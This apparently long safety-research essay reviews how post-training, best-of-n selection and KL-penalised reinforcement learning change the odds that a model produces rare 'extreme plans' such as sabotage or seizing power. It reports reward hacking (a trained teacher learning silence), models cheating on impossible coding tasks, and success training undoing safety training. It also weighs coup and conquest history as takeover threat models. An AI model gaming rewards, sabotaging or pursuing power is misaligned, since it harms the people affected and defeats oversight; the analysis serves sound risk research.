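Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 models from the open Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks, including summaries, code and stories. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. All the models came from the same base model, but their later training differed. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety:

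| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Training on preferred answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think models learned from the written reasoning of only two other models, and they lost most of their variety at that stage. Instruct training started from the fine-tuned Think model but used examples from more sources, and it restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. RL-Zero models skipped both earlier stages and kept nearly all their variety, but they were much less accurate, getting 50% to 61% of school mathematics answers right on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

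Across all tasks, the effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. For stories it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although a judge model preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The wording of the Think model's stories became much more varied while their meanings became more similar. A developer who checks only for repeated phrases could therefore miss a drop in the variety of ideas.

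Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on one coding benchmark.

They also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Variety stayed low on most tasks, so they concluded that the loss is in the model's weights and that changing how answers are sampled can't fix it alone. But on news summaries, variety rose from 0.09 to 0.22, compared with 0.28 for the base model, though quality fell sharply. Skipping the reasoning is also only one of many possible changes to sampling, and a loss stored in the weights may still depend on the prompt.

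### What pass@k misses

Developers often check whether training has narrowed a model by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@k is coverage for correct answers, so for any one problem it depends only on k and the probability that a single attempt is correct.

Two models with the same total chance of a correct answer have the same pass@k, even if one uses a single correct method and the other uses twenty. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, demonstrated this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, either with reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on its own shortest correct answers. The number of different final answers in 32 attempts fell by 1.30 per problem with reinforcement learning and rose by 0.56 with fine-tuning, but pass@32 was almost the same, at 96.9% and 97.2% respectively.

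Most of the difference in the number of answers came from accuracy, because a more accurate model gives fewer distinct wrong answers. Even among correct solutions, the variety of three-word phrases was 15% lower after reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't establish which method narrows models more in general, because it used one small model, and Rath and colleagues cite larger experiments in which reinforcement learning made token choices more varied.

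Coverage is the right quantity for extreme plans, but only if it is measured on extreme plans. Neither a high pass@k on mathematics nor a low variety of answers is evidence of whether sampling can still produce such plans.

### Similar answers from different models

Using several models may add less variety than expected. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models, and analysed 25 models in detail. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

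Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated requests are a poor comparison. They found that answers to the same request typically have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The pairs in the original experiment scored that high two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither group measured how varied people's answers would be, and people also commonly use the metaphor "time is a river".

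Models used as scorers can also make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a test of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to only about two independent judges. A firm that asks nine models to check a plan for hidden harm may therefore get much less protection than nine independent judges would provide.

### Plans that are gone and plans that are hidden

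In the contract example, suppose post-training reduces the probability of sabotage plans from 0.1% to one in a million. Best-of-1,000 would then choose sabotage at most 0.1% of the time, instead of 63%. Post-training has nearly eliminated these plans if the reduction holds for every prompt, but it has only hidden them if another wording restores the old probability. Anyone who uses that wording would again face the 63% risk.

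There is some evidence that rare ideas remain even under an ordinary prompt. Jiang and colleagues described answers to a request for a metaphor about time as forming two main groups, one about rivers and one about weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues classified 750 answers from 15 newer models and found that 80.5% used a river, but the rest included many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier or a candle. However, many of the rarest appeared only in answers that listed several metaphors. Answers with a single metaphor varied much less, and 85% of them used a river.

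In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models could still express a view after being trained to favour its opposite. They fine-tuned three models to take one side on everyday questions about values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. Early in training, the models already chose that side on nearly all new questions. They could still take the other side when told to, but this ability declined as training continued.

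At that point, the models mostly could not recognise which answer matched the view they had been told to take. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer from two options could still argue for it in their own words, so a multiple-choice test can overstate how much of a view is lost. Further training on recognising the two views restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the models' default choices.

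Someone who can train the model further may therefore still be able to recover a plan that no prompt brings back. But these were ordinary disagreements about values. Post-training often targets harmful requests directly and may suppress extreme plans more strongly or differently.

Rare plans can also disappear for good. *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites research showing that models trained repeatedly on text written by other models lose the tails of the distribution first. A better prompt can't bring back a rare plan that no longer appears in the training data, unless the model can put it together from other things it has learned.

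### How much variety returns

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. At a temperature of 2, the sampler replaces each token's probability with its square root and then rescales the results to sum to 1. If a plan depends on one unusual word with a probability of one in 10,000, and there is only one alternative, the word's probability rises to about 1%. But unlikely words also become more probable everywhere else in the text, so long texts often become incoherent.

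Jiang and colleagues therefore combined a temperature of 2 with min-p truncation, which in their setup dropped tokens less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. Even so, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. In the example above, min-p would remove the unusual word. Rath and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 in which a higher temperature made a model trained with reinforcement learning choose tokens as randomly as its base model. This narrowed the gap in pass@k at large k but didn't close it.

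Changing the prompt can increase variety more, but how much depends on the measure. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, across 12 topics. The most effective described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. It increased one measure of variety, based on the number of directions in which meanings differ, by 66% within a model and by 175% across all 15 models combined. But the effective number of separate ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, and the share of answers too unclear to classify roughly doubled.

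A system can also ask a model for many answers at once. In verbalized sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the model lists several answers with a probability for each, and the system picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this did about as well as a plain request for a list on simple questions with many valid answers. One answer covered 6% of the possibilities, ten covered 43% to 48%, and 1,000 covered 91% to 98%. These figures don't isolate the benefit of asking for a list, because any method would cover more with 1,000 answers than with one.

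Lists change the calculation for rare plans. The model writes the hundredth entry with the first 99 in its context, so it can avoid repeating them and move on to less obvious ideas. A list of 100 plans can therefore be more than 100 times as likely to include a rare plan as a request for a single plan. Best-of-n with 100 draws can't raise the chance by more than a factor of 100, because every draw comes from the same distribution.

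Someone with access to the weights can also replace some layers of a post-trained model with the corresponding layers from before post-training, a method described in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026). On open-ended questions, this increased variety in three model families while keeping most answers correct, and it added to the gain from verbalized sampling. Some of the variety that post-training had suppressed could therefore be recovered without new training data, though only by undoing part of the post-training.

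Developers may want this variety back simply because drawing many samples helps little if they all contain the same idea. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists nine methods that work without retraining, including random strings that push the model toward different answers. *PRISM* (2026) mentions newer forms of reinforcement learning that reward rare outcomes. None of these methods distinguishes an unusual bid from an extreme plan, so a developer who adds one to improve ordinary plans may also raise p. A low rate of extreme plans under the old prompt and settings would then be weak evidence about the new system.

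## How training after pretraining moves the distribution away from human text

Training can change the probability of a rare plan far more than picking the best of a thousand samples can. Most systems in public use sample plans from a post-trained model, so best-of-n makes a plan at most n times as likely as it is under that model. If training has already made an extreme plan a million times as likely as it was under the human-like base model, best-of-n can make it up to n million times as likely as it was under the base model.

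Training can also make extreme plans rarer. Safety training rewards refusals and penalises harmful outputs, whereas reinforcement learning that rewards only success favours any extreme plan that succeeds.

### What KL-penalised reinforcement learning aims for

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes outputs, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training tries to maximise

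average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution by this measure is

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any distribution the model might learn, one can rewrite the first expression as

β × log Z − β × KL divergence from the best distribution

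The first term is the same for every distribution. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only for the best distribution. The best distribution is the tilted distribution that soft best-of-n approaches as n grows, with β in place of λ.

Z cancels in the ratio of two plans' probabilities, so training multiplies that ratio by e^(difference in reward/β). With a difference of 2 and β = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸. A plan that starts with a probability of one in a billion and earns 2 points more than every other plan would end up with a probability of about 33%.

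In the contract example, suppose the reward is the estimated chance of winning, which is 0.9 for sabotage and about 0.5 for everything else. With β = 0.1, ideal training raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to 5.2%. With β = 0.05, it raises it to 75%. Selection after training increases the probability further. If the scorer ranks sabotage first, best-of-50 picks it 4.9% of the time with the original model and 93% of the time with the model trained at β = 0.1.

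If all rewards lie within a range of R, training and best-of-n together can make a plan at most n × e^(R/β) times as likely. With R = 2, β = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this limit is about 5 × 10¹¹, and selection alone would need about 500 billion samples to match it. A plan with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ in the base model could reach a probability of about one in 2,000.

A developer who fixes both R and β therefore gets a limit that holds for every plan, though often a loose one. Many developers don't fix β. Kwa and colleagues note that some adjust it during training to keep the divergence near a target. Others leave the penalty out, as the developers of Olmo 3 did in the reinforcement learning stage that Karouzos and colleagues examined. Without a penalty, training that fully maximized the reward would produce a model that always gives the highest-reward output. The actual model stays near its starting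 point only because training is imperfect and eventually stops.

### Why a small KL divergence can hide a large change

A limit on the total KL divergence does little to keep rare plans rare. If training raises a plan's probability from p to P and scales everything else down evenly, the divergence is

P × log(P/p) + (1 − P) × log((1 − P)/(1 − p))

The table gives the cost in nats:

| Starting probability | Raised to one in 10,000 | Raised to 1% | Raised to 50% |
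|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0004 | 0.08 | 6.2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.15 | 9.7 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.002 | 0.22 | 13.1 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.004 | 0.40 | 22.3 |

A plan with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ is 100 trillion times rarer than one with a probability of one in a million, but making it happen 1% of the time costs only about five times as much. With a total divergence of D nats, a plan's final probability can't exceed

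(D + log 2) / log(1/p)

At a KL divergence of 10 nats, which is typical for OpenAI's reinforcement learning, training can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion plan to at most 52%, and that of a plan at 10⁻²⁰ to at most 23%, whereas the best-of-n limit falls in proportion to the plan's original probability.

These are worst cases, since training moves toward a rare plan only if the plan earns a high reward. Errors in the reward can give a rare plan a high reward. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are distributions with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. They construct such distributions by raising the total probability of all outputs with rewards above a very high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs then add at least c to the average, but the probability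 that has to move shrinks as t grows.

Suppose rewards average zero and follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Raising the probability of outputs with rewards above 1,000 to 1% increases the average reward by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of outputs with rewards above a million to 0.001% produces the same increase with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If rewards followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, a 15-point increase would require a divergence of at least 37.5 nats.

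If the extreme rewards are errors, the model's outputs are no better than before, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) However, they also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the average true value rise without limit.

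They also searched for token sequences that would get unusually high rewards from Starling 7B, an open reward model. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only about 0.026. So the KL penalty can be a strong defence against gibberish that a reward model scores highly, but it is weaker against plans in ordinary language, because the same plan can be worded in many ways and the probabilities of those wordings add up.

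Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but can cause other problems. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would ignore gains and losses beyond the cap. A planner with capped penalties would likewise treat a catastrophe as no worse than the mildest harm that reaches the cap.

### Staying close to a model of people

The penalty keeps a system close to a model of people, but not necessarily close to people themselves. Suppose people never take some action, but a model trained on their behaviour gives it a probability of 0.5%. By the measure that training minimises, the model is only 0.005 nats from people. By the penalty's measure, an agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes takes that action.

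Cohen and colleagues proved that this gap can make the penalty ineffective in new situations. Their theorem assumes an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Suppose something simple happens for the first time. For every hypothesis that fits the record so far, another fits it equally well because it makes the same predictions up to that event, but it then predicts that people will pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible.

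The second program needs extra code only to describe the event and the reward, and to search for a good strategy. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the second program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore start pursuing its reward almost optimally with a total divergence of about Δ bits, however long it continues. If Δ were 100, the divergence would be about 69 nats over the agent's lifetime, so only a fairly tight lifetime limit would prevent the switch.

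More data about people barely helps. As the record gets longer, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They also showed that it is worse to limit total variation distance, another common measure, which is the largest difference in probability for any set of outcomes. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that best serve the flawed reward, even with a perfect model of people. A KL limit at least prevents actions that had zero probability from becoming possible.

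Their experiment used Mixtral, an open base model, to play a student in a written conversation. A second copy, trained with reinforcement learning, played the teacher and earned a reward based on how positive each student reply was. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. Conversations had a fixed length, so the teacher could collect more rewards by keeping every exchange short.

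With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student fell silent too. With 10 nats, it managed this only part of the time. The first few replies used most of the nats, because a model that has just seen several silences predicts more of them. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations 85% of the time against the 10-nat teacher and 89% of the time against the 20-nat teacher.

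A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the trained teacher had probably moved further from human behavior than from the model. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A low divergence per token can therefore be misleading for a long plan, because the first unusual steps may make the later ones look like a natural continuation.

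The experiment supports only part of the theory. It doesn't test the claim that the most rewarding strategies are simple, because silence is simple for reasons other than being the best strategy. Real networks may also err in the opposite direction from the ideal predictor. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks. Away from the demonstrations, the networks' predictions had almost no uncertainty, even where they were poor. The penalty then pulled the robot strongly toward a bad guess. An agent has less room to exploit such a penalty, but the penalty doesn't keep the agent close to what an expert would do.

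As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a cautious imitator that can ask a person what to do. It keeps every hypothesis about people that still has substantial weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

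The imitator never makes an action more likely than people do, provided the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps, which is very likely with a low enough threshold. A KL limit relative to the imitator then holds relative to people too, and an action that people would never take stays impossible. Requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a group of ordinary models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible. They expect it to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best a system could achieve. The guarantee also covers only things the demonstrators never attempt, and some people do attempt to seize power.

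### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

The exponential formula assumes that training takes every plan's reward into account. In practice, the scorer can only reward plans the model has written. With eight samples per problem, a one-in-a-million solution turns up in about one of every 125,000 sets of samples. So reinforcement learning may greatly amplify moderately rare outputs and leave the rarest ones alone.

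Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found evidence for this on mathematics, coding and visual problems. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base or starting models usually caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table follows one seven-billion-parameter model on test problems during training:

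| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model could solve 23 and the trained model 19, all of which were among the 23. Some correct answers are lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They found at least one valid solution for most problems. They also checked how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, though only for two problems. The answers resembled those the base model was most likely to write.

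They suggest two reasons why language models differ from the Go programs that discovered new strategies through self-play. A language model has far more possible outputs, and its training starts from a model of existing text. Starting there makes it possible to find successful outputs, but most outputs that depart from that model are nonsense and earn no reward. By contrast, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's solutions let it solve more problems at every number of attempts. Training on another model's outputs could therefore introduce a plan that was practically absent before.

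Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same benefit without training. Their method, power sampling, is designed to draw each text in proportion to the fourth power of its base-model probability, so a text that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The sampler repeatedly picks a random point in its draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable the two versions are. It uses no scorer and generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

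On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, power sampling raised one model's accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On a coding test outside the training subject, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the trained model. The largest reported advantage, 73.2% to 13.4% with a different model, is less informative because training had lowered that model's score from 21.3%.

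Power sampling makes individual rare texts rarer, but it can make a rare kind of plan more common. Suppose 99% of the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 wordings of ordinary plans, and one extreme plan has only one wording, with a probability of 1%. After power sampling with an exponent of 4, the extreme plan has a probability of about 91%, because its wording was more probable than any other single text.

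Later work made power sampling much faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gained speed by focusing on the few points in a text where the model is most uncertain. But on harder problems, power sampling no longer matched reinforcement learning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. In tests on two years of these problems, power sampling did no better overall than always choosing the most probable next token.

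Zhang and colleagues then combined the two models. They sampled each token from the base model unless the models' top choices differed, in which case they used the trained model's choice. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checked its work, cut accuracy to 4.5%.

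Changing 4% of tokens is a large shift. A token that isn't the base model's top choice has a probability of at most one half, so about 250 such choices in a typical answer of 6,200 tokens make that exact text at least 10⁷⁵ times as likely as it was under the base model. But in the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, most of the changes affected only the wording. An exact text can therefore become enormously more likely even if the idea behind it was already common.

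With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So reinforcement learning can teach useful choices even when the trained model's own coverage doesn't improve, though Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that it creates solutions the base model could never produce.

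*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the model at sub-tasks it can already solve and combining them into longer solutions. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that a model in standard training learns nothing from problems it never solves, and argues that some outside structure must first make the rewards informative.

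The disagreement is partly about what counts as new, because a language model gives every text some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution in an astronomical number of attempts. In the five-step example, training only reweights steps that the base model could already take, yet it makes the full solution 59,000 times as likely. For extreme plans, the size of that increase matters more than whether the result is called new.

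For ordinary reinforcement learning on short problems, the 2026 evidence fits reweighting better. For instance, in Rath and colleagues' experiment with a small model, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on easy problems but made no significant difference on hard ones. But the models in these tests had at most 32 billion parameters, and the leading companies train far larger ones. Long tasks also offer many intermediate steps to reward, so training on them could build up a plan that the base model would almost never write in full.

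### How far safety training lowers the odds

The same formula applies to penalties. If an extreme plan loses 2 points of reward for being harmful and β is 0.1, ideal training divides its relative odds by about 5 × 10⁸. A plan with a probability of one in 1,000 would fall to about two in a trillion. This could easily outweigh the effect of later selection, since best-of-1,000 raises a plan's probability by at most a factor of 1,000.

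Later training can reverse the reduction. If the same plan earns 2 extra points because it succeeds, the two effects cancel and its odds return to where they started. The order makes no difference under the ideal formula, so success training can undo earlier safety training. A developer therefore needs a penalty for harm larger than the advantage an extreme plan gains from succeeding.

A KL penalty does little to hinder safety training, because eliminating a one-in-a-million plan adds only about a millionth of a nat to the KL divergence. A bigger obstacle is that training acts directly only on what the model writes, and ten million sampled outputs have about a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-billion plan. Developers can write prompts that make harmful plans more common during training, but for the rarest plans they have to rely on the model to generalise from more ordinary harms.

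Long tasks make this harder because each step in a five-step plan might be common enough for success training to reinforce, while the complete plan is too rare for safety training to penalise. A model could become much better at gaining access, money and cooperation before it wrote an extreme plan that a scorer could reject. Penalising the individual steps would help, but many of them are also part of legitimate work.

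The evidence on difficult or unfamiliar tasks mostly concerns cheating, which is far less serious than seizing power. GPT-5.6 rejected shortcuts in written dilemmas but usually took them on impossible coding tasks, so safety training may work less well when a model acts than when it converses. But cheating rates varied widely between models in *CheatBench* and between prompts in *ImpossibleBench*, so a high rate isn't inevitable. Training against extreme plans may work better than training against cheating, since extreme plans are easier to recognise as wrong and earn reward less often.

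Uneven safety training can leave much more risk than its effect on a typical request would suggest. Suppose all requests are equally risky before training, which then makes extreme plans a million times rarer for 99.9% of requests and has no effect on the rest. The average probability of an extreme plan falls only about a thousandfold, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the unaffected 0.1%. A developer who tested only ordinary requests would see the millionfold improvement and miss most of the remaining risk.

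## Whether human writing contains workable plans for seizing power

Human writing describes hundreds of successful seizures of national power, but their success seems to have depended heavily on who carried them out, and reading about what a general did doesn't give someone a general's position.

Four claims are easy to confuse here: that people have written down plans that worked, that a model can combine fragments of such writing into a workable plan nobody has written, that a scorer can tell workable plans from plausible ones, and that a plan would work for whoever holds it now. In the product p × A × w, what people have written and how models recombine it affect p, the probability of extreme plans. The scorer's judgement affects A and w, and the holder's position affects only w. Each claim needs different evidence, and showing that one is true does little to establish the others.

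### Coups that succeeded

Histories, memoirs and political science cover national coups extensively. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 attempts in 94 states, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the chief executive, and they count it as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. By 2024 their dataset recorded 245 removals, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular transfers of power. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger in August 2026, and they expect to revise the dataset substantially soon.

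A success rate of about one half is high for such an ambitious goal, and it supports the claim that some recorded plans have worked. But the definition covers only people who already belong to the state apparatus, and they made these attempts when they thought the moment was right. The rate therefore doesn't estimate how often a coup plan would work for a reader who tried it.

Even among insiders, position makes a large difference. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, separated coups led by elite officers, who were part of the political leadership, from those led by other officers. Their percentages imply these numbers for 1950 to 2017:

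| Leaders of the attempt | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite officers | 191 | 146 | 76.4% |
| Other officers | 286 | 83 | 29.0% |
| All | 477 | 229 | 48.0% |

Predicting success for every attempt led by elite officers and failure for all others would have been right 73% of the time, compared with 52% for always predicting failure. Which group led an attempt therefore predicts a good deal of the outcome, without any information about the plan.

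Albrecht and colleagues classify coup leaders by their place in the political elite, not by rank. Colonel Nasser led coups in Egypt in 1952 and 1954. Albrecht and colleagues count the first as an outsider's coup, even though a general took part, and the second as an insider's, because Nasser had joined the ruling junta by then. They attribute the gap between insiders and outsiders to insiders' greater capacity to coordinate. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of office, since elite officers may also be better at judging when to act.

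The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review of a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, gives a similar explanation. People caught up in a coup can't easily tell whether it will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is very dangerous, so the outcome depends on communication and coordination among the security forces. Learning this from the book doesn't earn a reader any officer's trust.

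Some seizures require even more power at the outset. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, in which sitting national leaders illegally weakened other institutions to keep or extend their authority. Powell and Thyne exclude such cases. Only a country's leader can carry out a self-coup, so most people who read about one couldn't copy it.

Coups also depend on circumstances. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts about 29 coups and attempts from 2010 onward, 22 of them in the lowest tier of countries on the United Nations' index of human development. A country that has had a successful coup is much more likely to see another attempt. One explanation is that soldiers and some civilians come to regard a coup as an acceptable way to settle a crisis. The first coup may therefore encourage imitation, but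 the poverty or weak institutions behind it may also have persisted.

Suppose one in 100,000 of a language model's users is an elite officer in a country where a coup is feasible, and that a plan taken from the record works 76% of the time for those users and never for anyone else. If all users were equally likely to receive such a plan, w would be about eight in a million. That average would understate the risk from the few users for whom the plan could work, especially if they were more likely than others to ask for one.

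An AI agent with the plan would hold no office either, but its operators might have given it access to money, software or confidential information. It might also be able to do many things at once, which no past plotter could. The historical record is therefore weak evidence about whether an old plan would work for an AI system, and it could make the plan seem either more or less likely to work than it is.

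### Conquest by small forces

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three conquests by outsiders to dispute the idea that a group must have more power than the rest of the world combined before it can take over. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro conquered empires in the Americas with small Spanish forces. At about the same time, Afonso de Albuquerque led a Portuguese campaign to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

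Afonso's campaign is in some respects the most surprising, because Portugal was a very small state and Europe had no obvious technological advantage over India, China or the Middle East. According to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Afonso usually had only about a thousand European soldiers but had completed the plan by 1513.

Critics of the essay point to disease as a major cause of the Spanish victories. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, an extract from a history textbook, supports them. Smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521, and the textbook gives this as much weight as military resources and strategy in explaining the city's fall. Cortés also had local allies. A plan copied from his campaign would lack both the epidemic and the allies.

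Disease doesn't explain the Portuguese successes in the Indian Ocean, so it can't account for all three cases. But Afonso mainly took trading ports, which is much less than conquering whole societies. The three cases are also all famous successes. They leave out the small expeditions that failed, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had read more history and his overall opinion hadn't changed.

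These cases are good evidence that a small group can sometimes defeat a much larger society. They are weaker evidence that it could do so with only a written plan, because all three commanders began with ships and armed men. Others did try to repeat one of these successes. Macmillan notes that as news of Cortés's victory spread, other Spaniards set out to win riches of their own, the most important being Pizarro.

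### What the record leaves out

Most plans to seize power probably never reach the historical record. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours because news reports often miss them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. Counting the conspiracies lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%.

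Those 281 are only the conspiracies that someone discovered and reported. If there were nine abandoned or undetected plans for every recorded attempt, a 50% success rate among attempts would mean a 5% success rate among plans. Nobody knows the real ratio. Memoirs may add to the bias, because winners have more opportunity to publish and good reason to credit their planning rather than luck.

Publishing a method also helps those who want to stop it. Governments can read the same histories as plotters and change who holds which command or whom they trust. Powell and Thyne's data only partly support this argument. Coup attempts became less frequent after the 1960s, as one would expect if governments had learned to prevent them. But of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010, 12 succeeded, a higher rate than before. Better defences may stop weak plots before they are attempted, so the success rate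 of attempts could rise even as plotting became harder. Eighteen cases are also too few to establish a trend.

A plan in fiction has to satisfy only the reader, so a novelist can give a conspirator loyal helpers, good luck and opponents who miss the obvious. A prompt that sounds like the opening of a thriller will make such plans more likely. A scorer that has learned about politics partly from the same fiction might not give them lower scores.

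Controlling the world would also take far more than a national coup. A coup usually takes over a state that already has an army, a tax system and officials who will keep working. No one has ever taken over the world, so no history describes a plan that did it. If someone had to seize ten states, each with an independent 50% chance of success, all ten attempts would succeed about once in a thousand tries. The attempts wouldn't really be independent, because an early success could provide resources for the next attempt but would also warn every other government.

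A national coup is still an extreme plan as defined here and could do enormous harm. But evidence that people have written down how to take over a country is not evidence that they have done the same for disempowering humanity.

### Combining fragments into new plans

A model could write a workable plan even if no single text contains one. Suppose a plan needs five unusual elements, and each appears in 1% of relevant texts, independently of the others. One text in ten billion would contain all five, so a collection of a million texts would almost certainly not include one. A model that had learned how often each element occurs could still combine all five about once in ten billion attempts.

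Stepwise selection could find a workable plan much sooner, but only if the scorer rated each useful element highly. A power grab has no exact test like those used in program search, and an element may look useless until the rest of the plan is in place.

The five-element example also assumes that the elements work together. A method that succeeded with a loyal army may fail without one, and an alliance that worked in one country may make no sense in another. Combining parts of successful plans therefore produces more plans, but not necessarily more workable ones, and a combination can be worse than any of the plans it came from.

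Language agents record their goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language and use a language model to act on them. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that people can predict and explain such agents much as they do other people. By contrast, they worry that systems like AlphaGo could defeat humans with unfamiliar strategies. They estimate that language agents should lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by about a factor of ten.

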